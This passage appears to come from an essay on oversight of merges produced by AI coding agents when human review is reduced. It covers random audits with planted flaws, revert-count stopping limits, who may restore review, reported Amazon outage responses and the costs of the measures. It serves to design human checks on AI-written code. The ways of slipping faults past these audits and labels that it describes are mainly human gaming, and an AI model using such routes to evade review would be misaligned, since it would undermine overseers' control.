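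This is true only if the auditor would have seen the flaw. Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A company can test its auditors by adding changes with known flaws to the sample they read. If they find 75% of those flaws, the limit for 300 clean audits is 3 / (300 × 0.75), or about 1.3%. If they find half, the limit is 2%. Planted flaws are often easier to spot than real ones, so even these limits may be too low.

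A limit of 1% may also be far too high. With 10,000 unreviewed merges a year, it allows up to 100 serious faults. This could be acceptable if "serious" means that a page looks broken, but not if it means that strangers can read customers' addresses. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean audits, so it may be simpler to keep reviewing the changes before they merge.

The auditor should also check whether each change belonged under the rule. According to Phamous and colleagues, when an engineer at Vercel reports a wrong risk label and staff agree, the staff add the pull request to the labelling model's test set. Such reports depend on someone noticing the error, whereas a random audit also covers changes that nobody has questioned.

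Engineers can still audit merges that look suspicious, but they should count these separately, because a sample chosen for its problems is a poor guide to the rest. The count should also start again when the company changes its agent, its AI reviewer or the types of change it exempts, since three hundred clean styling changes, for example, are no evidence about changes to payment code.

### Stopping the trial and restoring review

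The company should base its limits on the changes that lost their reviewer, not on all its pull requests as Vercel did.

Suppose the company expects to merge 1,000 changes a quarter without review, and developers reverted 0.4% of similar changes when people still reviewed them. If that rate holds, about four reverts a quarter would be normal. If the company stops the trial at nine reverts, it has about a 2% chance of stopping when the rate hasn't changed, but only a 41% chance of stopping when the rate has doubled. Lowering the limit to seven raises the chance of a false alarm to 11% and the chance of detecting a doubling to 69%.

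The company should prefer the lower limit because responding to a false alarm is cheap. It could restore review for a few weeks while it investigates, and reviewing the shop's roughly 77 covered changes would cost about $3,100 a week.

Fault counts are a poor way to decide how to respond to the worst faults. If an unreviewed change exposes customers' data or takes the wrong payment, the company should restore review for that type of change the same day, then work out the cause. One such fault doesn't prove that review would have prevented it, but the company can investigate that while people are checking the code.

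The review policy also has to give a named person the power to restore review. The engineer on call is a good choice because they see incidents first. They should be able to turn the approval requirement back on in the merge settings without asking the manager whose throughput target would suffer. Lifting the requirement again should take longer and need agreement from someone with no stake in the merge count.

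Restoring review protects only later changes. Faults merged while review was reduced are still in the code, so engineers should also audit the changes merged since the last clean check, starting with the riskiest parts. They need enough time for this, and some of them need to know the code already. This is another reason to keep reviewing a random share of changes throughout, since it helps engineers stay familiar with the code.

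### Amazon's response to its outages

Amazon reportedly restored some checks in March 2026, although it disputes an important part of the reporting. Citing the Financial Times, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that left shoppers unable to check out or see prices for six hours. Amazon discussed the incidents at a meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting and reported that an early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. That reference was removed before the meeting.

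The Financial Times also reported a new approval rule at Amazon, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, Amazon's head of e-commerce services, reportedly told staff that more senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement.

Amazon says in its public statement that the incidents were separate and unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false". Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a commercial reason to prefer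 this account, but it also has far better access to the records than anyone outside the company.

NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, reports a broader rule, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that enforced the company's reliability rules. Treadwell described the aim as "controlled friction", a phrase that CNBC also reported from internal documents.

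Amazon's denial and the reported reset can both be accurate. A rule that every change to a critical system needs two reviewers applies whether or not the engineer used AI, so it isn't a new requirement for engineers who work with AI tools. The senior sign-off is harder to reconcile with Amazon's denial. Treadwell may have proposed it without the company adopting it, or the newspaper may have misunderstood the email. The sign-off is therefore best described as reported and denied.

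According to the documents NDTV cites, Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to an incident on 2 March that showed customers incorrect delivery times and led to about 120,000 lost orders. An outage on 5 March, after someone released a change without the formal documentation and approval process, led to 6.3 million lost orders. If this is right, the much larger loss happened because someone bypassed an existing check, so a new rule about AI-assisted code might not have prevented it.

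Amazon has confirmed one earlier case of added review. In December 2025, an interruption in one of its 39 cloud regions affected a tool that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times blamed AI, but Amazon blamed a person's error in setting access permissions, which it said could have happened with any tool. Amazon listed "mandatory peer review for production access" among its new safeguards. A company can therefore add human checks without accepting that AI caused the problem.

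Other companies could copy two features of the reported reset. It covered a defined list of systems, chosen by how much harm a fault could do, and didn't depend on anyone admitting they had used AI. It also had an end date, which makes restored review easier for engineers to accept. But the checks shouldn't end on that date if the faults have continued, so a company should pair the date with a condition, such as a full quarter without a serious incident. None of the reports shows whether Amazon's extra reviewers caught any faults.

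### Whether the measurements are worth the trouble

A manager could reasonably object that all this costs too much and that people can manipulate the new measures as easily as the merge count. Amazon's engineering leaders make part of this case in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo published by Terkowitz (2026). They would prefer to measure long-term outcomes, but these arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends, so in some cases they use AI adoption or counts of code changes and reviews instead. They call these measures "deeply flawed" and warn that using them as targets can do harm, but they have found that the measures correlate well with the results that matter and expect this to continue for some time.

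If that is right, a company could save the expense and track the merge count instead, but the correlation may not hold once a colleague no longer has to accept each merge. Terkowitz and the other leaders rely on engineers' sense of ownership to keep targets from causing harm. This may work in a team that isn't under pressure to double its output.

Whether the checks are worth their cost depends on how many changes skip review. Suppose a company spends 200 hours a year on the measurements and another 200 on audits (300 audits at 40 minutes each). At $120 an hour, that comes to $48,000. If 10,000 changes a year skip a $40 review, the company saves $400,000, far more than the checks cost. If only 500 changes skip review, it saves $20,000, which doesn't cover the full set of checks. A small team could then exempt only changes that can do almost no harm, read a few of them each month, and keep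 reviewing everything else as before.

Gaming is the more serious problem. If managers reward substantive reviews and one written comment is enough to count, reviewers can write "looks good" on everything. Engineers can repair a fault without recording an incident, or describe a risky change so that it gets a low-risk label. Keeping these measures out of individual performance reviews helps. Recording finished tasks beside merges makes it easier to notice when engineers split their work into more merges.

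Random audits are the best protection because the author doesn't know which change an auditor will read. An empty comment or a false label also won't hide a fault from someone who reads the code properly. Auditors can become careless too, or feel pressure to find nothing. Planted flaws would expose carelessness, and auditors who don't report to the team's manager have less reason to give in to pressure.
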